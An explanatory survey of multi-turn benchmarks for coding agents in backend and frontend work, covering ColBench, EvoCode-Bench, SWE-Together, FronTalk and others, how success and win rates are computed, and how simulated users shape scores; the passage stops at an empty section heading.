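# Benchmarks for multi-turn coding agents in backend programming and frontend web design: how success rates and win rates are defined

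## What the benchmarks test and how a run proceeds

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Multi-turn coding benchmarks test agents, which are language models that act repeatedly toward a goal by asking questions, writing code or using tools. The agent builds or extends a piece of software for a customer or colleague, often over several exchanges. A second language model usually plays the customer or colleague, because human testers are slow and expensive and rarely answer the same way twice.

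The benchmarks cover two kinds of software, which are scored differently. Backend code runs on the server, where it calculates prices, stores records and decides who may change what. Frontend code produces the page that appears in the browser. A program can check a backend by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs with known answers. This yields a success rate, the share of tasks that meet the full pass condition. A web page has no single right output in that sense, so benchmark designers measure how closely it resembles a target, test it by operating it in a browser, or compare two pages side by side and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that one agent wins.

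### A small example

Suppose the owner of a guest house wants a booking site and asks an agent for a function that computes the price of a stay. The benchmark's designers have already written a correct version, called the reference solution, and they hide it from the agent. In the reference solution, a night costs 100 euros, Friday and Saturday nights cost 20% more, and a stay of seven nights or longer gets a 10% discount. In the opening message, the owner mentions only the 100-euro rate.

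This owner is a simulated user, a language model that plays the part and can read the reference solution. It explains the weekend rate only if the agent asks whether prices vary by day of the week. Once the agent submits its function, the benchmark runs hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the agent cannot see. One test books a Friday and a Saturday night, for which the correct price is 240 euros. A function that ignores the weekend rate returns 200 and fails, regardless of code quality.

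The owner also needs a page with a calendar, a running total and a button. Here the reference solution might be a finished page, which the simulated user compares with the agent's draft before describing the differences. Or there may be only a list of checks instead of a reference page, such as whether the total changes when two dates are picked and whether a confirmation appears when the button is pressed. A browser agent, a model that operates the finished site in a browser, can run these checks.

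A model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the model's commands, returns their output, keeps the conversation history and enforces the run's limits. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on backend tasks in three harnesses. The model's success rate was about 50% in OpenHands and below 20% in mini-SWE-agent.

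### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

Researchers use "multi-turn" to describe either a conversation in which the user writes again after the agent replies, or the work within a single reply. In the second case, the agent might open a file, edit it, run the program, read the error and edit again without further input from the user. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes this distinction and sorts earlier benchmarks by it. It is clearest to use "turn" for one user message plus the agent's whole reply, and "step" for one model call or tool action within a turn.

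Published papers do not use "turn" consistently, so their turn counts need converting to common terms. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) allows 20 "turns", meaning steps, for each user request. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the user's messages "rounds" and also uses "turns" for steps. It reports about 591 turns per task for Claude Opus 4.7, or about 68 steps per request, since an average task has roughly nine requests.

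Some benchmarks have conversation but hardly any steps. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, in which each turn is a single reply from the model. The same is true of the web-page dialogues in *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). In ABC-Bench, no user speaks after the opening instructions, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than 60 steps per task. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also has steps but no conversation. EvoCode-Bench, EvoWeb and SWE-Together have both conversation and steps.

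Benchmarks began with single answers and moved toward this mixture. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written problems in which unit tests decide whether a model's answer works. *MINT* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) combined tool use with user feedback simulated by GPT-4, over at most five turns. Its 586 problems, 136 of them programming problems, came from existing datasets. It found that a ranking based on single answers can change with interaction. With one turn, Claude 2 beat Claude Instant by 26.4% to 12.1%, but with five turns it lost by 39.9% to 45.9%. In 2024, SWE-bench moved the tests to real code repositories but kept the user's request fixed. ColBench, released in March 2025, covered both backend and frontend collaboration. Many more appeared in 2026, from ABC-Bench and FronTalk in January to EvoWeb and several others in October,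 including *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026), a framework that pairs a simulated user with a validator that checks the user's messages.

### Three designs

ColBench tasks deliberately omit details that the agent has to get from the user, such as the weekend rate, so the benchmark partly measures whether an agent notices missing information. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach from short functions to whole projects, with 100 tasks that draw on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client until it decides to start building, and it can't ask anything after that. This cut-off has some basis in the real conversations. Where clients disclosed requirements after their initial request, an average of 69.2% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the recorded exchange.

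SWE-Clar also tries to measure understanding separately from building. After the agent finishes asking questions, the benchmark copies the conversation into two isolated runs. In one, the agent writes the software, and in the other it answers questions about what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on its answers, while 67% of its programs passed every test. The 20-point gap doesn't cleanly measure requirements the agent understood but didn't deliver, because a half-right answer earns half credit while a half-right program earns none. It does suggest that asking good questions is only part of the difficulty.

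*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a variant in which the simulated user complains about the result instead of answering questions. The agent receives a vague request for a website and starts building immediately. A browser agent tests the site, and the simulated user turns the failures into feedback, which reveals details missing from the request. The agent then tries again, for three rounds in all.

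In EvoCode-Bench, EvoWeb and FronTalk, the difficulty comes from a series of requests, each of which builds on code the agent wrote earlier. On the booking site, the owner might first ask for the price function, then for discount codes, then for prices that include tax. If the agent breaks the weekend rate while adding the codes, it has caused a regression. In EvoCode-Bench, engineers wrote the chains of 5 to 15 requests in advance, and every task includes at least one correction and one conflict with an earlier requirement. EvoWeb has 32 web applications, each developed through ten requests, and the agent does not see test results along the way. FronTalk also has ten requests per website, which a simulated user rephrases to fit the current page.

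In ABC-Bench and BackendForge, the agent gets its complete instructions at the start and then works through many steps. Guo and colleagues explain that if the request is vague, a failure may come from misreading the request, designing the wrong interface, writing faulty code or botching the deployment, and the score cannot show which. A full specification removes the first two causes, but it also makes the task less realistic. Wang and colleagues object in *Asuka-Bench* that users seldom write a full specification before they have seen anything. Both points seem right, which is a reason to read scores from benchmarks that give full specifications separately from scores from those that don't.

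Whether conversation raises or lowers success rates depends on how much the single-turn agent is told. In ColBench, conversation supplies details that the single-turn agent never receives, and it raises GPT-4o's backend success rate from 16.2% to 40.4%. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) starts from existing single-request tasks and gives the single-turn agent the whole specification. When a simulated user instead reveals the requirements bit by bit, the agent gets no extra information and has the added work of collecting the pieces. The best models' success rates then drop from roughly 50% to between 25% and 27%.

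### The parts of a run

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first message to the final score. The AI company Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and the scoring logic a "grader".

The task supplies the opening message, any starting files and the material for scoring. For the price function, the agent might receive one sentence and the function's name and inputs. In BackendForge, it receives a written specification and a formal description of every operation the finished service must support.

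The user may be a fixed list of messages or a model that reacts to the agent. In SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues reconstructed each simulated user from a recorded session between a real developer and a coding agent. The simulated user stays silent unless the agent's progress calls for one of the original developer's interventions.

The agent then works within limits, and the choice of limit can change which agent ranks first. ColBench stops after ten exchanges. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on bug fixing and counted successes after each turn. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn (31.9%), Claude Opus 5 led at most of the limits in between, and GPT-6 Astra led by the eighth turn (81.9%).

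The benchmarks differ in when they test the software. ColBench scores only the final function or page. EvoCode-Bench tests the program after every request and uses fail-stop scoring, which ends the run at the first failure and gives no credit for later requests. EvoWeb also tests after every request but lets the agent continue after a failure.

The judge decides whether the software passes, or which of two results is better. It may be a set of hidden tests, a browser agent, a person, or a formula such as ColBench's measure of how similar two web pages are. A reference solution makes the judging repeatable, but it commits the benchmark to one version of what the user wanted. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have only a general idea of the product, and accept the simplification for reliability. But Anthropic describes a model that failed an evaluation as written even though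 its solution served the user better.

Last, the benchmark combines all the runs into one score, and the rule it uses can change which agent ranks higher. For example, suppose there are four tasks with ten hidden tests each, and a task counts as a success only if every test passes. An agent that passes every test on two tasks and none on the other two has a success rate of 50% and passes 50% of the tests. An agent that passes nine of the ten tests on every task has a success rate of zero, even though it passes 90% of the tests. Win rates also depend on the baseline, which is the fixed opponent the agent is compared with. ColBench uses GPT-4o's pages, and FronTalk uses a set of reference websites.

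Each row of the table gives the best published result for a model without extra training on the benchmark's own tasks. These scores cannot be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because they come from different rules and different generations of models. ABC-Bench's top agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while SWE-Clar's tests nine months later included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Benchmark | Date | Task | Source of turns | Headline score |
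|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColBench, Zhou and colleagues | March 2025 | Python functions and web pages | Agent's questions and drafts, up to 10 exchanges | 40.4% success on backend tasks (GPT-4o) |
| ABC-Bench, Yang and colleagues | January 2026 | 224 backend tasks in existing repositories | None; tool steps only | 63.2% success (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| FronTalk, Wu and colleagues | January 2026 | 100 websites | 10 requests each | 75.0% of tests passed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
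| EvoCode-Bench, Shen and colleagues | May 2026 | 26 evolving programs | 5 to 15 requests each | 54.0 out of 100, fail-stop, four attempts (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Asuka-Bench, Wang and colleagues | June 2026 | 50 web applications | Feedback on failed browser tests, three rounds | 52% of projects completed (GPT-5.4) |
| SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues | June 2026 | 109 repository tasks | Simulated user built from a real session | 63% success (Claude Opus 4.8) |
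| BackendForge, Guo and colleagues | July 2026 | 56 complete backend services | None; tool steps only | 28.6% success (GPT-5.5) |
| EvoWeb, Nukrai and colleagues | October 2026 | 32 evolving web applications | 10 requests each | Grade of 0.694 out of 1 (Claude Fable 5) |
| SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues | October 2026 | 100 freelance projects | Agent's questions before building | 67% success (GPT-6 Astra) |
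| UserSWE, Wu and colleagues | October 2026 | 72 bug-fixing tasks | Simulated user with a changing manner | 81.9% success by the eighth turn (GPT-6 Astra) |

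## ColBench: two collaborative tasks and their four scores

Zhou and colleagues at UC Berkeley and FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, built ColBench (short for Collaborative Agent Bench) largely to train agents by reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training shifts it toward whatever scored well. This is partly why the tasks are short, there are thousands of them, and a program can score every attempt. The benchmark has two halves, Backend Programming and Frontend Design, with two scores each.

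### A backend run

The agent has to write one Python function of up to 50 lines from a description that omits much of what it needs to know. In one task, the function must process events and interactions in the life of someone called Renesmee and return a summary of the interactions. The description doesn't specify how events are represented as data, which interactions count, or whether the summary is a sentence, a list or a set of totals, all of which are defined in the reference solution.

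In each exchange the agent either asks a question or submits its function. It can't execute the code before submitting it. To submit, it writes "I WANT TO ANSWER:" followed by the code. Submitting ends the run.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training agents to ask useful questions, reproduces a successful run. The agent first asked how the input data was organized. It might have been one flat dictionary (a Python collection of named values) or lists with further dictionaries inside them. After the simulated user answered, the agent wrote correct code for that structure. If the agent had guessed wrong, its code would probably have failed most of the tests, even if the rest of the function was sensible, because it would have looked for the data in the wrong place.

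Ten hidden tests then check the function. The backend half has 10,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks. In the official setup, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, simulates the user. Zhou and colleagues allow a smaller model to save memory, but warn that the results may differ from the published ones.

### A frontend run

In the frontend task, the agent writes a web page of about 100 lines of HTML. Firefox renders each draft, and the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B, acting as the simulated user, describes how the draft differs from the reference page. The agent learns what the user wants mostly from these corrections.

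In the guest house example, the reference page might have a dark green header, with a photograph on the left and the booking form on the right. The opening description is only that a small guest house wants a page for taking bookings. The agent's first draft has a white header and a form in the middle. The user replies that the header should be dark green and that the form belongs beside a photograph. The second draft fixes both, but the photograph is too small, and the user says so. This goes on until the agent settles on a final page or reaches the limit of ten exchanges.

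The agent doesn't need vision. Llama-3.1-8B, the agent in the official example, reads only text, so it has to turn a remark like "the form belongs beside a photograph" into HTML and rely on the simulated user to report how the result looks. The frontend score therefore depends partly on how well the user describes a page, and a vague description can lower the similarity score in a way the agent can't correct.

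The frontend tasks come from WebSight, a public collection of synthetic web pages. For each page, WebSight stores the HTML and the website idea that a language model used to generate it. ColBench gives the agent the idea as the opening description and keeps the HTML, with its links replaced, as the reference solution. The description is vague without anyone having to remove details, because the idea came first and the page is just one way to carry it out. The preparation script takes 20,000 entries and puts 10,000 in the training set. The published results use 500 of the remaining 10,000.

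### How the four scores are computed

Both backend scores come from the same ten tests per task. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the function for task $i$ passes test $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ tasks, the fraction of tests passed is

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}x_{ij}$$

and the success rate is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{10}x_{ij}.$$

The product is 1 only if all ten tests pass, so a function that passes seven of them adds 0.7 to the first sum and nothing to the second.

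$F$ can never be lower than $S$, because every successful task also counts in full toward $F$. Kong and colleagues report 28.5% of tests passed and a success rate of 34.2% for one experimental variant of their training method, but those two figures can't both be right for the same set of runs.

The two scores also give the average share of tests passed on failed tasks, which is $(F-S)/(1-S)$. In the same paper, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passes 52.9% of tests and succeeds on 40.3% of tasks, so its failed functions pass about 21% of their tests. A missing detail evidently tends to spoil most of a function's outputs rather than just a few, as it would if the agent had misunderstood the format of the input.

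The frontend scores start from CLIP, an image model that converts a screenshot into a vector, a long list of numbers. If $a_i$ is the vector for the agent's final page on task $i$ and $r_i$ the vector for the reference page, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s_i=\frac{a_i\cdot r_i}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert r_i\rVert}.$$

The first frontend score is the mean of $s_i$ over all tasks. The second is the agent's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is the share of tasks on which the agent's page has a higher similarity to the reference than GPT-4o's page does.

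Win rate and mean similarity can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose GPT-4o's pages have a similarity of 0.75 on each of four tasks, while another agent scores 0.76 on three of them and 0.40 on the last. That agent has a win rate of 75%, but its mean similarity is 0.67 against GPT-4o's 0.75. The win rate doesn't account for the size of each difference, so three gains of 0.01 outweigh one loss of 0.35.

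GPT-4o's entry in the win-rate column is 50.0 by definition, regardless of how good its pages are, because it is compared with itself. The official evaluation script prints only the mean similarity, so anyone who wants a win rate also needs GPT-4o's pages for the same tasks.

### What dialogue and training added in 2025

On the 1,000 backend test tasks, GPT-4o wrote 162 correct functions (16.2%) without dialogue and 404 (40.4%) with it. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, reached 22.4% with dialogue and no special training, which is higher than GPT-4o's score when it couldn't ask questions. For these tasks, access to the missing details mattered more than the difference in ability between the two models.

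A simple model of the task shows why an agent that can't ask does so badly. Suppose the description fits $M$ equally likely functions. An agent that learns nothing more will pick the right one with probability $1/M$ at best. Kong and colleagues prove a more general result for this idealized case. To succeed with probability of at least $1-\delta$, the information that passes from the user's replies into the agent's later messages must, on average, add up to at least

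$$\log M-h(\delta)-\delta\log(M-1),$$

where $h(\delta)=-\delta\log\delta-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$. Say the owner of the guest house may or may not have a weekend rate, a long-stay discount and a tourist tax, which makes eight possible functions. For a 90% chance of success, the bound comes to about 2.25 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so two such answers aren't enough. Real descriptions are less evenly ambiguous, and a good programmer can often guess the likeliest version. This is presumably how GPT-4o got its 16.2%.

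An agent can be trained to ask better questions, but each run is scored only at the end. If an agent asks five questions and its function then fails, the score doesn't show which questions were useful. SWEET-RL, the training method that Zhou and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, addresses this by training a critic, a second model that can read the reference solution and scores individual turns. Because the critic can see the weekend rate in the reference solution, it can learn that a question about weekends was useful, even in a run that failed for another reason. Its score for turn $t$ is $A_t=\frac{1}{L_t}\sum_{l=1}^{L_t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{t,l}\mid h_t,a_{t,<l},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{t,l}\mid h_t,a_{t,<l},c)}$, where $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the agent's message of $L_t$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $c$ is the reference solution, $\pi_\theta$ gives the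 critic's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the model it started from. The critic learns from pairs of complete dialogues about the same task, one with a better result than the other, and training raises the sum of $A_t$ for the better dialogue relative to the worse one. The agent then writes several candidate messages at the same point in a conversation, the critic ranks them, and a second round of training makes the agent more likely to write the high-ranked ones. The agent never sees the reference solution, so it has to learn which kinds of question tend to help.

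For the backend task, SWEET-RL training started from 15,000 dialogues recorded with Llama-3.1-8B before this training. It raised the model's success rate from 22.4% to 40.4%, the same as GPT-4o's. On the frontend task, the model's win rate rose from 33.8% to 48.2%. Both results were about six points higher than those of the best competing multi-turn training method.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the small model can match or exceed GPT-4o. It ties on success rate and is slightly behind on win rate, winning 241 of 500 pages where an even result would be 250, a gap small enough that it may well be noise. The small model was also trained on 10,000 tasks of this kind, while GPT-4o had no such training. Both models date from 2024, and the scores are best read as a record of what dialogue and training could add to models of that generation.

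### What "backend" and "design" mean here

Each task in the Backend Programming half of ColBench is to write a single function, with no server, database, login or existing code to work around. The tasks mostly test whether an agent can find out what the function should do and then write it. That is useful to know, but it is a small part of what a backend developer does. An agent could do very well on these tasks and still be unable to build one of the complete services in BackendForge.

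"Frontend Design" is also a loose name, because the design already exists and the agent has to reproduce it from someone else's description without seeing it. A page that is clearer or more attractive than the reference gets no credit for that, and its differences will usually lower its similarity score. Because a screenshot doesn't show whether the booking form works, a page with a dead button can score as well as one that takes bookings.

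ColBench uses a fixed reference for reliability. This suits the benchmark's purposes but would be a poor choice for a study of design. Without the reference, the simulated user might change its preferences halfway through or praise two incompatible drafts. SWEET-RL also needs a reference because its critic would otherwise have no extra information for judging a turn.

Agents in the frontend task are told in their prompt that their efficiency will be judged, but none of the four scores measures it. An agent that reaches its final page in two drafts scores the same as one that takes ten, although a real customer would surely notice the difference. Kong and colleagues tracked the number of exchanges while training agents on the backend task. Their agents asked more at first, while their messages got shorter, and later needed fewer exchanges. With UserRL, an earlier training method, the number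 of exchanges and the message length both fell from the start, and agents often committed to an answer before they knew enough.

### Later use of the backend half

Kong and colleagues use only the backend tasks. They explain that the frontend tasks need a vision-language model to compare rendered pages, which they consider outside the scope of their paper. The simulated user and the scoring do need such a model, but the agent itself can be a text model, as in the official Llama example.

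InfoPO assigns credit to individual turns without a critic that reads the reference solution. It computes the probability of the message the agent wrote after a user's reply, then recomputes it with the reply replaced by "No information found." The question that prompted the reply gets a reward equal to how much higher the average log-probability per token is with the real reply, which is zero if the reply changes nothing. A reward of 0.69 means the reply made each token about twice as likely on average.

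This reward is added to the usual reward for passing tests, and it counts for more when the test results give the agent little to learn from. Kong and colleagues have the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts. Early in training on ColBench, all five attempts got the same result on roughly a third of the tasks, which leaves an ordinary method with nothing to compare. The agent still needs the test results, however. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a success rate of 28.5% when trained without them, compared with 43.9% with the full method and 15.3% with no training. Learning to ask informative questions seems to provide part of the improvement, and the rest has to come from learning to write code that passes.

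*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test procedure but trains the small model differently. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, monitors training and intervenes. It can change the rewards, the training settings and the simulated user's behavior while training continues, or restart training from the beginning. On ColBench, the agent abandoned the first three runs after finding serious problems, and the fifth produced the final model. The test tasks, the simulated user for testing and the scoring rules stayed fixed throughout.

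The table gives scores from both papers in percent. Every test used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The last column uses the formula for failed tasks given above.

| Agent | Training on ColBench | Tests passed | Success rate | Tests passed on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 52.9 | 40.3 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 51.5 | 38.2 | 22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 46.3 | 34.2 | 18 |
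| Qwen3-4B | None | 27.2 | 15.3 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B | InfoPO | 55.3 | 43.9 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | EAU | 68.5 | 60.0 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 24.2 | 14.0 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | InfoPO | 53.4 | 42.6 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | EAU | 65.9 | 53.3 | 27 |

Training raises Qwen3-4B's success rate from 15.3% to 60.0%, but on the tasks it still fails, the average fraction of tests passed rises only from 14% to 21%. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from tasks that moved to a full pass. The success rate and the fraction of tests passed rank all nine agents in the same order, so the choice between these two backend scores doesn't affect the ranking of these agents on ColBench.

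Both papers use "Pass" for the fraction of tests passed and "Succ." for the success rate, so a "Pass" of 0.553 doesn't mean that 55.3% of the functions were correct. The 36.7% improvement over InfoPO that Cai and colleagues report is relative, while SWEET-RL's six-point advantage was absolute. In absolute terms, the improvement over InfoPO was 16.1 percentage points, from a success rate of 43.9% to 60.0%. The EAU result also took up to five training runs plus the work of the supervising agent, and the methods in the two papers didn't have equal amounts of computing power.

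The scores in the table aren't directly comparable with the results from 2025 because the simulated users differed. GPT-4o scored 40.4% with Llama-3.1-70B as the user, and GPT-4.1 scored 40.3% with GPT-4o-mini. Kong and colleagues checked how much the simulated user matters by testing their trained Qwen2.5-7B with different ones. The average of its two backend scores was 48.0 with GPT-4o-mini, 48.3 with GPT-4o-mini given a more helpful prompt, and 50.2 with GPT-4.1. Switching the user from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 therefore raised the average by 2.2 points, which is more than the trained model's 1.4-point lead over GPT-4.1 as an agent, whose average was 46.6.

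All of these users try to help. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adapts ColBench's backend task to users who don't, such as one who gets angry when the agent takes too long. In the original version of that behavior, for agents that carry out bookings and similar jobs, the user also got angry when the agent reported a failure. The ColBench version omits this because a ColBench agent only asks questions until it submits its function.

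## How the user is simulated

On ColBench's backend tasks, the simulated user sees the reference solution, only replies to the agent and always tries to help. Other benchmarks give the user less information, or let it complain, change direction or stay silent. These choices affect a task's difficulty, because an agent that does well with a patient, well-informed user may do badly with a vague one.

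### Four designs

A simulated user who can read the finished code can answer almost any question about it, including some that a real customer couldn't. The owner of the guest house knows that weekends cost more, but probably not whether the function should receive dates as text or as Python date objects. ColBench's hidden tests depend on details like this, so someone has to know them. But a user who can see the code may give away too much of the solution. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), which turns 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified into conversations, avoids this risk by giving the simulated user only the text of the original bug report, not the fix or the tests.

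In FronTalk, the simulated user works through ten fixed intents, such as adding a "Like" button to every comment. Before each request, a language model reads the website's current code and rewrites the intent to fit it. For example, "the submit button" may become "the submit button on the right", and if the intent is to add a navigation bar but the site already has one, the user asks for changes to it instead. Every agent gets the same intents in the same order, and the user moves on to the next intent even if the agent failed at the previous one. A visual version of this user sketches layouts and writes notes on screenshots of the site.

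For SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues kept 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions. They dropped sessions with too little back-and-forth, sessions whose code they couldn't restore, and work that depended on private accounts or live services, so the remaining sessions are tidier than ordinary programming. For each task, the simulated user receives the developer's goals and constraints and the circumstances in which the developer stepped in. After every agent turn, it reads a summary of what the agent did. It stays silent by default, but it can instead ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or tell the agent to inspect something external. Staying silent doesn't use up any of the developer's original follow-up messages.

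In Asuka-Bench, the user's complaints come from browser tests based on a detailed specification that the agent never sees. The user has no fixed schedule for revealing its details. Suppose the specification for the booking site requires the calendar to reject a departure date before the arrival date. The user complains after the first round if the agent leaves this rule out, and otherwise never mentions it. If the calendar doesn't work at all, the benchmark skips the tests that depend on it, and the user mentions only the broken calendar. Wang and colleagues found that this focus helped. In the second round, GLM-5 repaired 61.8% of its failed tasks, compared with 45.9% when the benchmark ran every test and the user complained about all the failures.

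| Benchmark | What the user is given | What it sees of the agent's work | When it speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBench | Reference solution | The agent's messages, or the rendered page | In reply to each question or draft |
| FronTalk | Ten fixed intents | Current code, or screenshots for the visual user | Once per turn |
| SWE-Together | Goals, constraints and reasons for stepping in, from a recording | Summary of the latest turn | When circumstances from the recording arise |
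| Asuka-Bench | Results of tests based on a hidden specification | The site's behavior in a browser | After each round with failures |

All four simulated users act only through messages, or drawings in FronTalk's visual version. A real developer might also open a file, run the tests or fix a line by hand. *SWE-INTERACT* gives its simulated user tools to inspect the agent's files and run commands. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), the user makes code edits that conflict with the task while the agent is still working. SWE-Together's user can't inspect files, run commands or edit code, and it can't interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn.

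A simulated user that can end the conversation also needs a rule for when to do so, because the agent may fail for lack of information if the user leaves too early. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* tracks which information the user has conveyed. If the user tries to leave before conveying all of it, the program makes it provide the rest first. A second check keeps the user from leaving while the agent is waiting for a confirmation.

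### How the user's manner changes the score

FronTalk gives the clearest evidence that how the simulated user communicates affects the pass rate, because it varies this while keeping the websites, the intents and the number of turns the same. All three of its users had the full intents. GPT-4o passed 56.0% of the tests with the standard user, who spells out each request. It passed 23.9% with a user who answers direct questions but volunteers nothing, and 16.4% with one who states only minimal requirements and otherwise picks among options that the model proposes.

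Part of the drop probably comes from the turn limit. A user can state ten detailed requests in ten turns, but an agent that first has to ask what the user wants has fewer turns left for building. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's limited ability to draw out what users want. That is plausible for an older model like GPT-4o, but separating the two explanations would require a run with more turns.

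King and Flanigan also tested the models without the user's help, by answering every question after the opening message with a reply that the user was not available. On a sample of 50 problems, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 68% to 40% and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%. Even when available, the simulated user didn't answer every question. In one conversation, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions about a simple bug, and the user answered two of them. GPT-5 never followed up on the question that mattered, and its fix was wrong. GPT-5-mini had asked two clear questions about the same bug.

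Models can perform worse when information is spread over several turns, even if the user eventually provides all of it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them gradually. Models lost track of earlier pieces, and repeating the instructions given so far helped only partly. Doing the same in FronTalk raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 56.0% to 62.3%.

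Models that start from a vague request can still catch up when they get feedback. Wang and colleagues gave six models either the full Asuka-Bench specification and one round, or a vague request and three rounds with feedback. After one round, the models scored 9 to 18 points lower with the vague request than with the full specification. After three, every model scored higher than it had with the full specification, by 8.7 to 26.6 points. This doesn't show that vague requests are better, because only that setup gave the models three attempts and a list of their mistakes. But the two setups can rank models differently. Qwen3.5-Plus scored higher than GLM-5 with the full specification (54.8% to 50.1%) but lower after three rounds of feedback (70.1% to 76.6%).

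*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* tests agents with simulated users who are difficult but still give all the essential information. These users ask for services the agent can't provide, drift into unrelated chat, lose their temper, or send messages that are extremely short or break off halfway. The program repeats any run in which the user leaves out any of the essential information. Booking and customer service agents still did markedly worse with these users than with cooperative ones. Performance dropped in a different pattern on ColBench, where the agent has no tools, so results with difficult users in one setting may not carry over to another.

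How users work can also change which agent ranks first. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 58 of SWE-Together's recorded sessions with five models. GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 third on the 26 tasks that opened with a detailed request, and they swapped places on the 32 that opened with a brief one. The two groups contain different tasks, and each model attempted each task only once, so the style of the request may not fully explain the swap.

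### How often simulated users go wrong

For FronTalk, human annotators checked what share of the test cases each simulated request conveyed. Written requests conveyed 98% of them, but drawings conveyed 76%. GPT-4o, which produced the drawings, sometimes misused its tools. In one case it placed the outline of a new button outside the image, so the agent could not tell that the user wanted one.

Wu and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Flash for the drawing, and the figure rose to 95% on a sample of 100 test cases. They also retested three models with the improved simulated user. The table shows the percentage of tests each model passed.

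| Model | Written requests | Drawings by GPT-4o | Drawings by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.7 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 43.8 | 30.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54.1 | 39.1 | 53.1 |

For Qwen3-VL-30B, the gap between written requests and drawings shrank from 15 points to 1. Most of its apparent weakness at reading drawings came from the simulated user's drawings, which didn't convey the intended request. For the other two models, roughly half of the gap remained. As on ColBench, scores from before and after such a change of simulated user aren't directly comparable.

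Dialogue-SWEBench simulates the user with Llama 3.3 70B, which drafts each reply, checks it for mistakes and rewrites it if necessary. Annotators looked for replies that departed from the bug report, stopped pursuing the goal or claimed actions the simulated user couldn't take. They found no such fault in 97.5% of 120 dialogues with the checking step, compared with 82.5% when the same model replied without it. Without the check, the simulated user claimed abilities it didn't have, such as running code, in one out of eight dialogues.

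These checks show that the simulated user kept to its script and role, but not that a real person would have said the same thing. For SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real developer and one with the simulated user, and asked which was real. The annotators chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments. This is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing, so they couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

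Kim and colleagues tested several kinds of simulated user, including SWE-Together's, on 89 recorded sessions. GPT-5.6 Luna played every simulated user, and another model labeled the errors. In 96.1% of its replays, SWE-Together's user let the agent carry on at least once where the real developer had stepped in. This user works from the developer's recorded messages, so when a new agent makes a mistake that the original agent didn't, none of the messages fits. In 77.5% of its replays, a simpler user with only a list of goals asked for something before the real developer had.

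For each thing the developer wanted, Kim and colleagues' own simulated user design records what would count as success and what led the developer to bring it up. After each agent turn, a model checks these conditions and writes a reply based on the result. This user was passive in only 5.6% of replays, but it asked for extra work in 52.2%, compared with 44.9% for SWE-Together's user.

To test whether the simulated users responded to the agent's actions, Kim and colleagues told one agent to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to, and a second, careful agent to avoid them. A good simulated user should be easier for the careful agent to work with. With SWE-WhatIf's user, the careful agent won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. With SWE-Together's user, it won 55.6%, which is not clearly different from chance. Kim and colleagues designed both the test and SWE-WhatIf's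 user, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### Would real users give the same results?

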